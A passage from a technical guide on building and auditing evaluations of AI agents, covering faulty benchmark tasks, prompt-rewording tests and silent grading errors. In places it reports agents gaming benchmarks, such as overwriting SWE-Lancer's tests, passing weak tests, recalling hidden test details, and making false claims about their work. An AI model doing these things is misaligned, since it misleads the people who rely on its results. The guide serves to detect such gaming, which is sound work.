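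Krentsel and colleagues trace this to two separate omissions. The team admits it hadn't thought to write down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The test data were also predictable, unlike real data. Random test values would have exposed this shortcut without supplying the missing requirement, while adding only the requirement would have left the tests unable to detect a violation. More reviewers would not necessarily have helped, since people or agents working from the same incomplete requirements can overlook the same thing. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recommends keeping some test cases out of the agent's development loop so that the agent can't fit its solution to all of them.

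### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

These faults are common in well-known benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions about a benchmark's tasks, grading and reporting, and applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten fell short in reporting, for example by giving no measure of statistical uncertainty. The researchers then ran experiments to see how much some of the flaws mattered:

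| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Doing nothing passes some tasks | Empty agent scores 38% on airline tasks, 6% on retail |
| τ-bench | Some tasks also require only a certain piece of text in the reply | Agent that prints the whole database scores 40% and 9.6% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests | Cheating agent scores 100% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary too little | Share of correct programs overstated by 31 points |
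| WebArena | Matching ignores irrelevant text; the LLM judge is unreliable | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release | Score of a leading agent 28 points too low |

The last column mixes different kinds of effect. The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are scores that a deliberately useless or dishonest agent could get. They show how easy the benchmark is to game, but not how far any published score is wrong. The KernelBench figure comes from regrading programs that an AI system had written, so it is direct evidence of inflated results. The OSWorld figure looks like an upper limit. Thirteen of the 46 browser tasks, or 28%, had broken, so the agent's score would be 28 points too low only if it would have passed all thirteen.

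KernelBench also includes tasks whose correct output barely depends on the input, so a program can pass many random tests without doing the calculation. One task applies softmax, which rescales a list of n numbers so that they add up to 1, and then takes the average. The average is always 1/n, so a program that ignores the numbers and returns 1/n passes every test.

Zhu and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks from those that leading developers used between January 2024 and March 2025, so the sample isn't random, and some of the benchmarks have changed since. But popular benchmarks probably get more scrutiny than a company's internal test set, so a team has little reason to expect its own first draft to have fewer errors.

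### Audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a good test of whether careful human review is enough to remove faulty tasks. To build it, OpenAI had three software developers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. In June 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, looked for the faults that remained. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved raises the figure to 10%, so they estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark was invalid.

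OpenAI's later audit, reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task calls for a tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task didn't describe. For example, one original fix had resolved three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the task text described only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

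The 59.4% is a share of the hard tasks, so it isn't directly comparable to Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which is still well above that estimate and excludes any faults in the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit. The groups examined different tasks and used different reviewers, which could explain much of the gap.

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

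- In the first, AI agents with access to each project's code ran tests and looked into why models had failed. They repeated the investigation several times, and a researcher then made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the task text, the tests and the gold patch before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

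OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. It sorted the faults into four types: tests that are too strict, tasks that leave out something the tests require, tests that cover too little of the requested feature, and task text that points towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about tests that cover too little. This was the most common label among the engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark, and among the agents for 4.1%.

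| | Brand and Denain, June 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
| Tasks reviewed | 40 that five agents all failed | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Judged faulty | 14 (35%) | 82 (59%) | 200 (70%) or 249 (87%) |
| Share of the benchmark | 5–10%, by extrapolation | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

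The estimate for SWE-Bench Pro could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, and any faults in them went uncounted. It could also be too high, because the reviewers saw only tasks that the filter had marked as suspicious, which may have made them quicker to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the reviewers would have addressed both problems.

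Models can also pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of those passes came from broken ones. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, at least 56 did. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated detail or seen the solution during training. A high score on a benchmark with unstated requirements can therefore reflect memory. OpenAI's February audit found GPT-5.2 relying on memory in SWE-bench Verified. One task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task text doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

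Both audits of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that models fail, so they mostly found tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept incorrect work are hard to find this way because models pass those tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe one from seaborn, a charting library. The code had to handle missing values in pairs of x and y, but in the test data, x and y were always missing together. An agent's patch removed missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, although it would fail whenever only one value of a pair was missing. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found similarly inadequate tests in about 5% of the Verified tasks. These tests raised scores by only about 2%, but correcting them changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

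### Testing a golden output before use

A team can find most of these faults before grading any agent by running a few cases with known verdicts:

| What to try | Required result | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution | Pass | Impossible tasks, some wrong golden outputs, unstable tests |
| An agent that does nothing | Fail | Golden outputs that match the starting state |
| Plausible wrong solutions | Fail | Weak tests, shortcuts |
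| An expert who sees only the task text | Pass | Unstated demands, missing alternatives |

A reference solution is a worked answer that passes every grader. Anthropic's engineers recommend writing one for each task, because it proves that the task is solvable and that the graders are set up correctly. It should go through the same tools and grading code as an agent's run, since that code can misapply a correct golden output. But passing doesn't prove that the task states everything the graders require, because whoever wrote the solution usually wrote the golden output too and knows the unstated requirements. In one SWE-bench Verified task, for example, the gold patch passes with a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions.

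The empty agent takes almost no effort to run. It should score zero on a sound benchmark, as Zhu and colleagues report it does on BIRD. An agent that refuses every request and one that prints everything it can find are also worth running. If the right outcome of a task is to change nothing, the team can pair it with a similar task that requires action, such as the same cancellation request for a refundable ticket, and count a success only if the agent gets both right.

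Wrong solutions take more thought, because they should resemble mistakes that an agent might make. For the booking, these include the right flight on the wrong day, a double charge and a cancelled flight home. In one type of attack in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites, the agent learns about a database by making it pause when a guess is correct. The grader passed any run in which the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the command never took effect. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5%. Testing the grader on a single failed attack containing that command would have revealed the problem. Krentsel and colleagues suggest also using adversarial reviewers, who look for solutions that meet the written requirements but defeat their purpose. A coding agent could do much of this search, with a person deciding which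 of its solutions are illegitimate.

The best protection against unstated demands is to have a second expert complete the task with exactly what the agent receives and submit the result for grading. If the result fails, either the expert made a mistake or the task needs work, and the two experts can usually settle which by comparing their solutions. Anthropic's engineers similarly say that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a run and that each should be able to pass the task. If there is too little expert time to test every task, testing a random sample will show roughly how many are faulty. With no faults in 40 randomly chosen tasks, up to about 7% of the whole set could still be faulty.

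Once several models have attempted the tasks, their results can help identify faulty ones. Anthropic's engineers write that if a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually at fault. The audits support a weaker claim, since reviewers judged 35% of the tasks that models failed or struggled with to be faulty in one audit and 59% in the other. Those rates are high enough to justify reading every such task, but deleting them all would also remove many fair tasks and make the benchmark easier. Tasks that every agent passes are also worth checking, especially hard ones. Agents consistently passed one CVE-Bench attack, which was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, because they could contact the server directly. Closing that route cut their success rates by 10%.

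### Keeping golden outputs up to date

A golden output that passes all these checks can still become wrong later. The OSWorld graders, for example, looked for particular elements on live websites, and the sites changed. Policy changes can also make golden outputs wrong. If the airline starts allowing changes to basic economy tickets, every golden output that refuses such a change becomes an error.

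Freezing the environment prevents much of this. The evaluator can save copies of the websites, fix the software versions and set the simulated date. But the environment in which the agent will work keeps changing, so the team must also update the frozen copy from time to time. Rerunning the reference solutions on a schedule is an easy way to detect tasks that have become impossible. It won't catch an outdated answer, such as the name of a company's former chief executive, because the stored solution still matches the stored answer. Somebody has to look those answers up again, and they are more likely to do it if each answer has a review date.

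The people who understand a task should decide its golden output. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the evaluation software, while domain experts and product teams write most of the tasks. For the booking agent, the person responsible for the airline's ticket policy should approve any change to a golden refusal. The engineers who build the agent will notice many faults, but they shouldn't approve the corrections alone, because they have an interest in the score and mostly read the runs that failed.

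After each revision, new scores also can't be compared with earlier ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows one way to manage this. It lists the 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out because they don't run reliably on its systems, notes an amended list of tests for one other task, and keeps a dated log of versions. After a major upgrade of the agent software and test environment in February 2026, Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and removed older results from the default chart. A team that changes only golden outputs can regrade saved runs instead of repeating them.

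Repairing a faulty task is usually better than dropping it. Cutting 50 airline tasks to 26 raises the standard error of a 50% success rate from about 7 percentage points to 10, and the remaining tasks may no longer represent the work. Dropping a task is the right choice when nobody can say what the correct outcome is.

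## Repeating golden tests with reworded prompts

Users won't phrase their requests the way the test's author did. One customer asks for a seat on Tuesday's morning flight to Denver, and another starts with how she wants to pay, but both requests should produce the same booking. An evaluator can test whether an agent handles these differences by rewording the prompt in ways that shouldn't change the right result, keeping the golden output fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes. The evaluator can paraphrase the prompt, reorder its requirements, change its format or add an irrelevant detail.

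Repeating a golden test with reworded prompts takes little work to set up because the golden output, which takes the most work, already exists. Interpreting the results is harder, since a changed verdict can come from the agent, the grader or chance.

### Edits that keep the golden output and edits that change it

Suppose the original request is "Please put me on Tuesday's morning flight to Denver and charge the card on file."

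| Edit | Right result |
|---|---|
| "Could I get a seat to Denver on Tuesday morning? Use the card on file." | Same booking |
| Payment first, flight second | Same booking |
| Adds "I'm visiting my sister" | Same booking |
| "8 December" instead of "Tuesday" | Same booking, if the simulated date makes them the same day |
| "One day this week" instead of "Tuesday" | The agent asks which day |
| "Wednesday" instead of "Tuesday" | A different booking |

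The last two edits need a new golden output. Other edits may or may not need one, depending on their wording. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) lists corrections in the middle of a task among the edits that should leave the result unchanged. If the original prompt said Tuesday, that is true of "Wednesday, sorry, I mean Tuesday" but not of a correction that ends on Wednesday.

Language models usually write the rewordings, and they can drop or blur a detail. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5.4 scored about 50 rewordings of each of four types, from 1 to 5, on how well they kept the original meaning. None scored 2 or below, which would mean that the intent had shifted or broken. But a score of 3 means that a parameter or constraint has become ambiguous, which is enough to change what the agent should do. For one type, the mean of 4.72 and standard deviation of 0.58 over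 46 rewordings imply that about three scored 3. An evaluator should therefore rewrite or drop any rewording that scores below 4.

Ambiguous requests are still worth testing if they have their own golden output. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) includes requests that could mean either of two available steps. The agent passes only if it takes no step and asks which one the user meant.

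The evaluator also has to choose whether to change the user's words or the system's. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of rewording instructions separately from that of changing the environment, such as by reordering data fields or renaming tool parameters. According to *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), most robustness studies of agents have varied the system's side, including prompt templates and tool interfaces. An airline should care more about how customers word their requests, because its engineers can't control that.

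### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test compares runs with each other, so it needs no golden output. The idea comes from software testing, where it helps test programs whose correct output isn't known in advance. As *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the tester states a relation that must hold between the inputs and outputs of several runs. For the booking agent, two wordings of one request should leave equivalent reservation databases, whatever those databases contain. Gupta compares end states because an agent may take a different route to the same booking and write a different closing message.

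The relation doesn't have to be equality. If a customer asks for the cheapest flight and then for the cheapest flight before noon, the second fare can't be lower than the first. Removing a flight that the agent didn't choose shouldn't change its choice. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a test that detects when agents complete a task inefficiently, which checking only the end state would miss.

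A team can run metamorphic tests on thousands of real customer requests without writing an answer for any of them. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will give one success and one failure in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The evaluator should therefore run the original prompt twice as a control, and compare the disagreement rate for those pairs with the rate for pairs of original and reworded prompts. Agreement alone proves little, because an agent that never touches the database passes every test that requires equal results.

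### Why a verdict changes

Chance produces more changed verdicts than people tend to expect. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, whatever the wording, and the evaluator runs each task once under each of five wordings. All five runs pass on 32.8% of tasks (0.8⁵), and all five fail on 0.03% (0.2⁵). The other 67% of tasks have mixed verdicts, which a developer could easily mistake for sensitivity to wording.

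Rewording the prompts is meant to find real changes in behaviour. For example, an agent might look up the booking when the customer writes "reservation" but search the help pages when the customer writes "trip". The agent has the right tool and can use it, but its choice depends on a word that shouldn't matter.

The grader can also react to wording or length while the substance of the agent's work stays the same. Chen and colleagues ran an experiment on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations, that probably shows this. They kept the model fixed, GPT-4o-mini with the conversation in its prompt, and changed only the instructions for answering:

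| Answering prompt | Average token F1 |
|---|---|
| From the paper on SimpleMem, a memory system | 18.7 |
| From the LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
| A request for terse answers | 52.9 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the whole difference to length, which is plausible because token F1 falls as a correct reply gets longer. But they report only F1 for this experiment, so the share of correct answers may have changed too. Running their LLM judge on the three sets of answers would have shown whether it did. Someone who compares F1 scores from two papers that used different answering prompts could see a gap of 34 points even if the memory systems performed equally well.

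### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Researchers have disagreed about how much of the effect of prompt wording comes from models and how much from graders. In 2023 and 2024, several groups, including Sclar and colleagues and Mizrahi and colleagues, reported that small changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's accuracy. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, in which labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

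Hua and colleagues suspected that the scoring method contributed to the variation between prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared rigid scoring methods with an LLM judge that saw the golden answer. With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

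The ARC-Challenge result doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because the rigid method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, whereas the judge graded a written answer. NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, is a fairer test because both methods graded written answers. There, the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.59 with word-level F1 to 0.87 with the judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it was 0.96 with either method, because the grading code could recognise equivalent expressions. Better code may therefore be enough to fix a grader that reacts to wording, without using a judge.

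People also graded one model's answers under all 12 templates for a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. All 12 answers got the same grade on 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that wording has little effect. The grade changed with the template on the other 27%, and on 48% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Labelling errors may explain some of these changes, because if people independently mislabelled 1% of answers, about 11% of questions would show a mixed result. Randomness between runs is unlikely to explain much of the rest, because the models always chose the most probable next word.

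These results are compatible with a steady average, because a model's accuracy hardly changes if a different template makes it miss some questions but get about as many others right. Hua and colleagues make a good case that the earlier studies overstated the effect on averages and rankings. But for a customer who makes a request once, in one wording, only the effect on that task matters.

### A design that separates the causes

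To tell the causes apart, an evaluator needs repeated runs and a second grader:

1. Write about five wordings for each task, including the original, and check that the golden output still fits each one.
2. Run the agent several times on every wording, always from the same starting state.
3. Grade the runs, and save the transcripts and end states.
4. Grade the same saved runs with a different kind of grader. If it is an LLM judge, give it the original request every time, so that the rewording can't affect its verdict.
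5. Read the transcripts of runs on which the graders disagree.

In this invented example, an agent attempted three tasks under five wordings each, five times per wording. Each closing message received a text score, and then a program compared the end states.

| Task | Passes per wording, text score | Passes per wording, end state | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | Chance |
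| B | 5, 5, 5, 0, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 0, 5 | The agent's behaviour |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 0, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | The text score |

Every task passes 20 of 25 runs on the text score, so the average doesn't show how the tasks differ. On task A, the passes vary about as much as expected from an agent with an 80% chance of success under every wording. On task B, all five runs with the fourth wording failed. An agent with an 80% chance of success would fail all five runs of a given wording only 0.03% of the time, so the fourth wording almost certainly changes what the agent does. On task C, the bookings were right under every wording, but some runs failed the text score because of something in their closing messages.

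A simple estimate of the effect of wording subtracts the variation expected from chance:

variance due to wording = variance of the pass rates across wordings − average of p(1 − p)/(r − 1)

Here p is the pass rate under one wording and r is the number of runs per wording. For task A, the estimate is 0.020 − 0.036 = −0.016, which is below zero and so gives no evidence of an effect. For task B, it is 0.200 − 0 = 0.200, a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. The estimate is rough for a single task, so the evaluator should average it over many tasks.

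With 100 tasks, this design takes 2,500 runs, but a smaller version takes 1,000. The evaluator runs each task once under each of five wordings and five times under the original wording, then compares the share of tasks with mixed verdicts in the two sets. If the share is about 67% in both, rewording has added little or no variation beyond chance. This version can show whether the full design is worth the money, but not which wordings cause trouble.

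### What to report

An evaluator should report the mean success rate, the spread across wordings, the rate under the worst wording, and the share of tasks that the agent passes under all wordings. Any one of these can mislead. Consider three invented agents that each attempt 100 tasks under five wordings, with no randomness:

| Agent | Mean | Range across wordings | Worst wording | Passed under all five |
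|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same 20 tasks under every wording | 80% | 80–80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fails a different 20 tasks under each wording | 80% | 80–80% | 80% | 0% |
| Fails every task under one wording | 80% | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |

The first two agents differ only in the last column. Rabanser and colleagues define prompt robustness as accuracy under paraphrase divided by accuracy under the original wording, with a maximum of 1. Both agents would score a perfect 1, although the second fails every task under at least one wording. The cap also makes the average too low when rewording has no effect, because chance still moves the ratio slightly above or below 1 and the cap lowers only the values above 1.

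Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency between identical runs separately, as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Reporting this average next to the rewording results helps readers see how much of the instability is unrelated to wording.

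The score on the worst wording needs careful interpretation because chance alone can make one wording score lower than the others. If the earlier agent with an 80% chance of success on every task attempts 100 tasks once under each of five wordings, its lowest score will be about 75% on average. With five runs per wording, the expected lowest score rises to about 78%. Repeated runs also give a better estimate of the last column in the table. For each task, the evaluator multiplies the pass rates under the five wordings, then averages these products across tasks. If the result is well below pass^5 for the original wording, rewording is causing failures beyond those due to chance, provided the original wording isn't simply the easiest.

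### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a strict version of the last measure to simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026). A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

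The best five of 18 models got 96–98% of answers right on a single try but passed only 85.8% of families on average. Some drop is inevitable because passing a family requires getting all 16 answers right. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. The measured pass rate is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families.

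The family score mixes variation between tries with variation between prompts. Kelly and colleagues also define a score for four tries at a single prompt, and comparing the two scores would help separate the two kinds of variation. Some variants have new objects, and therefore new golden answers, so a failure on one of them may mean that the variant is harder rather than that the model depends on phrasing.

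Kelly and colleagues used only seed questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary simple questions. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, and it would be useful to know how many families a person could get through without a mistake.

### Rewording tests on agents

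Humanity's First Exam has no tools or multi-step tasks. A misreading may do more harm in agent tasks because an early mistake can carry over into later actions, as *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* points out. An agent that takes "end my plan" to mean a downgrade may then change the price, send a confirmation and close the ticket. Agents can also recover from a misreading by asking a question or checking a record, so tests are needed to measure the net effect.

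Gupta tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, the success rate fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% with rewordings that included irrelevant details and corrections. Code checked the end states, so the wording is unlikely to have affected the grading. But each task was run only eight times per condition, so the rates correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs. Two bad rewordings could explain the whole fall if they made two tasks go from always passing to always failing.

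*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* gives a clearer result. It compared agents that had only a text record of their progress with agents that also had software to block steps it classified as finished or premature. Each request had three known phrasings, and switching among them made no real difference. The success rate went from 97% to 98% for agents with the strictest blocking software and from 33% to 30% for agents with only the raw transcript. When a different language model wrote new phrasings, the agents with blocking software did worse, while the text-only agents' results did not change. The software misinterpreted some of the new requests and reported that a step was already done or blocked when the agent still had to do it, so the agent skipped the step.

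The software around the model failed on the new phrasings, although the model itself handled them. An evaluator who tested only the model, or only phrasings the developers already knew, would have missed the fault. Evaluators should therefore keep some wordings hidden from the agent's developers.

The effect of rewording may be larger when the prompt leaves the agent free to choose what to do. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed agents in simulated public services and gave some of them no goal. When the prompts were reworded without changing their meaning, one model went from spending about three turns per run probing the limits of its environment to almost none. In an education scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. The first result comes from a pilot of 80 runs across eight combinations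 of model and prompt, so its figures are rough, but both changes are large. Because a prompt with no goal has no single right result, these changes in behaviour are not necessarily failures.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks and found that consistency between identical runs and the ability to predict failures most need research; they did not include robustness. For many agents, repeating the original prompt may therefore expose more unreliability than rewording it, so an evaluator with a small budget should start with repeated runs.

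### Errors that stay the same under every wording

Rewording a prompt exposes a fault only if the fault appears under some wordings and not others. An agent that always misunderstands the baggage policy will fail under every wording, and a metamorphic test would pass it because the runs agree with each other. An agent that does nothing would likewise pass roughly the same τ-bench tasks however the customer phrased the request.

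Likewise, if the golden output is wrong, a correct agent fails all 25 runs of the task. The agreement among the 25 verdicts can look like strong evidence against the agent, even though every verdict depends on the same reference.

If one language model writes all the rewordings, they may all be polite, complete sentences, while real customers leave out words, misspell cities and put two requests in one message. Taking some wordings from real conversations, with personal details removed, guards against this better than generating more.

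Rewording the prompt helps diagnose a task that a strong agent always fails. If the agent fails all 25 runs under five wordings, poor phrasing probably isn't the only problem, so an expert should check the golden output first.

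## Checking that the grading code ran as intended

Even a correct golden output can't grade a run if the grading code never compares the run with it. When something goes wrong, grading code often returns a zero instead of stopping with an error message as most software does, and that zero looks the same as an ordinary failure. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that Verifiers, a software library for training language models, gives a zero when its scoring function crashes.

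### How agent grading fails silently

Code that grades an agent needs a signal that the run is over. τ-bench compares the databases only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. If an agent books the Denver flight, says goodbye and shuts down before the customer replies, τ-bench never compares the databases and records a zero.

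The grader can also add entries to the agent's log. To compute the correct end state, τ-bench resets the database and runs the golden actions with the same code that ran the agent's actions. That code logs every action it runs, so the golden actions are recorded as if the agent had taken them.

When developers release a new version of a grader, the old scores usually stay on the leaderboard, so one column can mix results from several versions. Regrading the saved runs should make the scores comparable again, if the new code can read the old files.

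In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found all of these problems on two carefully maintained public leaderboards, Princeton's HAL and the τ²-bench leaderboard. The audit used only published files.

### HAL's ungraded runs

HAL tested the same models on τ-bench's airline tasks with Tool-Calling, agent software written for that benchmark, and with the Generalist, HAL's general-purpose agent. On the leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline*, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 56% with Tool-Calling and 18% with the Generalist at the same reasoning setting. Liu looked at the 41 of 50 tasks whose golden actions read or change the database and found that the Generalist trailed by 13 percentage points over nine models. A reader could easily have concluded from these results that general-purpose agents do worse on specialised work.

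The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's. The Generalist sends one closing message and exits. If it has already transferred the customer to a human, the grader runs. Otherwise, the simulated customer usually doesn't send the stop signal, so the grader doesn't run. HAL recorded these ungraded runs as failures. They stopped after a median of nine actions, far below any step limit.

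Liu graded them by replaying the agent's own actions in a fresh environment and applying τ-bench's rule. This raised the Generalist's success rate from 0.30 to 0.43, which eliminated the 13-point gap.

Most of the gain came from tasks that a run passes if it leaves the database unchanged, which is also how an empty agent scores 38%. On tasks that require a change, the rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, because of 23 runs in which the agent had made the required change. The regrade is good evidence that the comparison was unfair, since Tool-Calling had already been getting credit for unchanged databases. It is weaker evidence that the Generalist can do 43% of the tasks, especially as Princeton HAL has since dropped 24 of the 50 for faults such as wrong answer keys. Although the two agents tie overall, the Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, including by 11 points with o3,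 and leads by 11 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had only one or two runs per task, too few to tell whether the smaller gaps are real.

Every row of the leaderboard had a tick to show that the HAL team had reproduced the result, but running the same code again also reproduces its faults.

### Golden actions in the agent's log

Golden actions were listed among the agent's actions in 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the log contained the complete golden sequence. A grader that searched the logs for required actions would have passed all 58. Anyone who trained a model on the logs would also have trained it partly on the benchmark's answers.

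Deleting the golden actions from the end of each log doesn't fully solve this, because in some runs the agent's closing message comes after them. Liu's first audit looked only at the end of each log and missed 73 Generalist runs, an error Liu corrected in November 2026. The final version passed a stronger check, in which rerunning the grader at the point where each graded run ended reproduced the recorded verdict in all 1,951 cases.

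HAL's costs were wrong as well. The code added up the usage that two layers of software had recorded for the same model call, which exactly doubled the reported cost of 70 of 134 runs but left 46 correct. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because the error was uneven, it also distorted cost comparisons between agents.

### Three regrades of τ²-bench

Liu also regraded saved τ²-bench runs with different versions of the grading code and the tasks:

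| Domain | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Announced corrections to the grader | One model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | New success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts changed; scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points |
| Telecom | New code misread four old files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking corrections were sound, and the developers had warned that scores from the two versions were not comparable. They gave no such warning in their list of changes to the airline tasks, although the new criteria reversed the ranking of two models.

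The telecom scores were wrong. Some τ²-bench runs have no simulated customer, and the agent uses the customer's tools itself. The regrading code recognised such runs by looking for one agent name, but a closely related agent had produced the four files. The code therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to one of them returned "not found". The code printed a warning for each call but still reported a score. One file fell from 0.99 to 0.17. Another file, recorded under the expected name, kept its original score, which suggests that the name check was the cause.

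### How the maintainers responded

Liu reported the HAL faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, the team describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound, warns that some costs are too high and tells users to remove the golden actions from the logs. The response was quick and open, but the team had not changed the scores, costs or files by 3 November. The τ²-bench maintainers had not replied to Liu's report by then, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault was awaiting approval.

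A note on a web page doesn't reach people who have already downloaded the data. Liu suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors in the dataset itself, so that later copies include it.

Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such faults are. Liu expects more of them because other benchmarks also start grading when a conversation ends and replay golden actions through the agent's environment. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a different kind of fault, a scoring bug in HCAST (a set of tasks used by METR) that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

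### Rechecking recorded passes

The HAL audit mostly recovered successes that the leaderboard had counted as failures. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, looked for the opposite error. They trust a recorded pass only if it meets four conditions:

- Running the benchmark's grader again on the saved output confirms the pass.
- The agent worked out the answer or legitimately read it, and didn't make it up or copy it when the task required a calculation.
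- The agent's final message contains no serious false claim about what it did.
- Five repeated runs of the task all fall in the same band: pass, partial or fail.

Fixed rules decide each verdict, although GPT-5.5 labels some of the evidence by majority vote. The researchers ran five agents on 108 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. They applied all four checks to the 50 tasks that they had repeated with every agent, which gave 84 recorded passes. They also checked 180 passes from public runs on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench. Adding up their results for the individual agents gives these totals:

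| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Regrading did not confirm the pass | 34 | 24 |
| Answer judged unearned, or no verdict | 31 | 19 |
| Serious false claim | 7 | 12 |
| Result changed band across five runs | 20 | 68 |
| Met all four conditions | 19 (23%) | 76 (42%) |

Some passes failed several checks, so the rows don't add up to the total.

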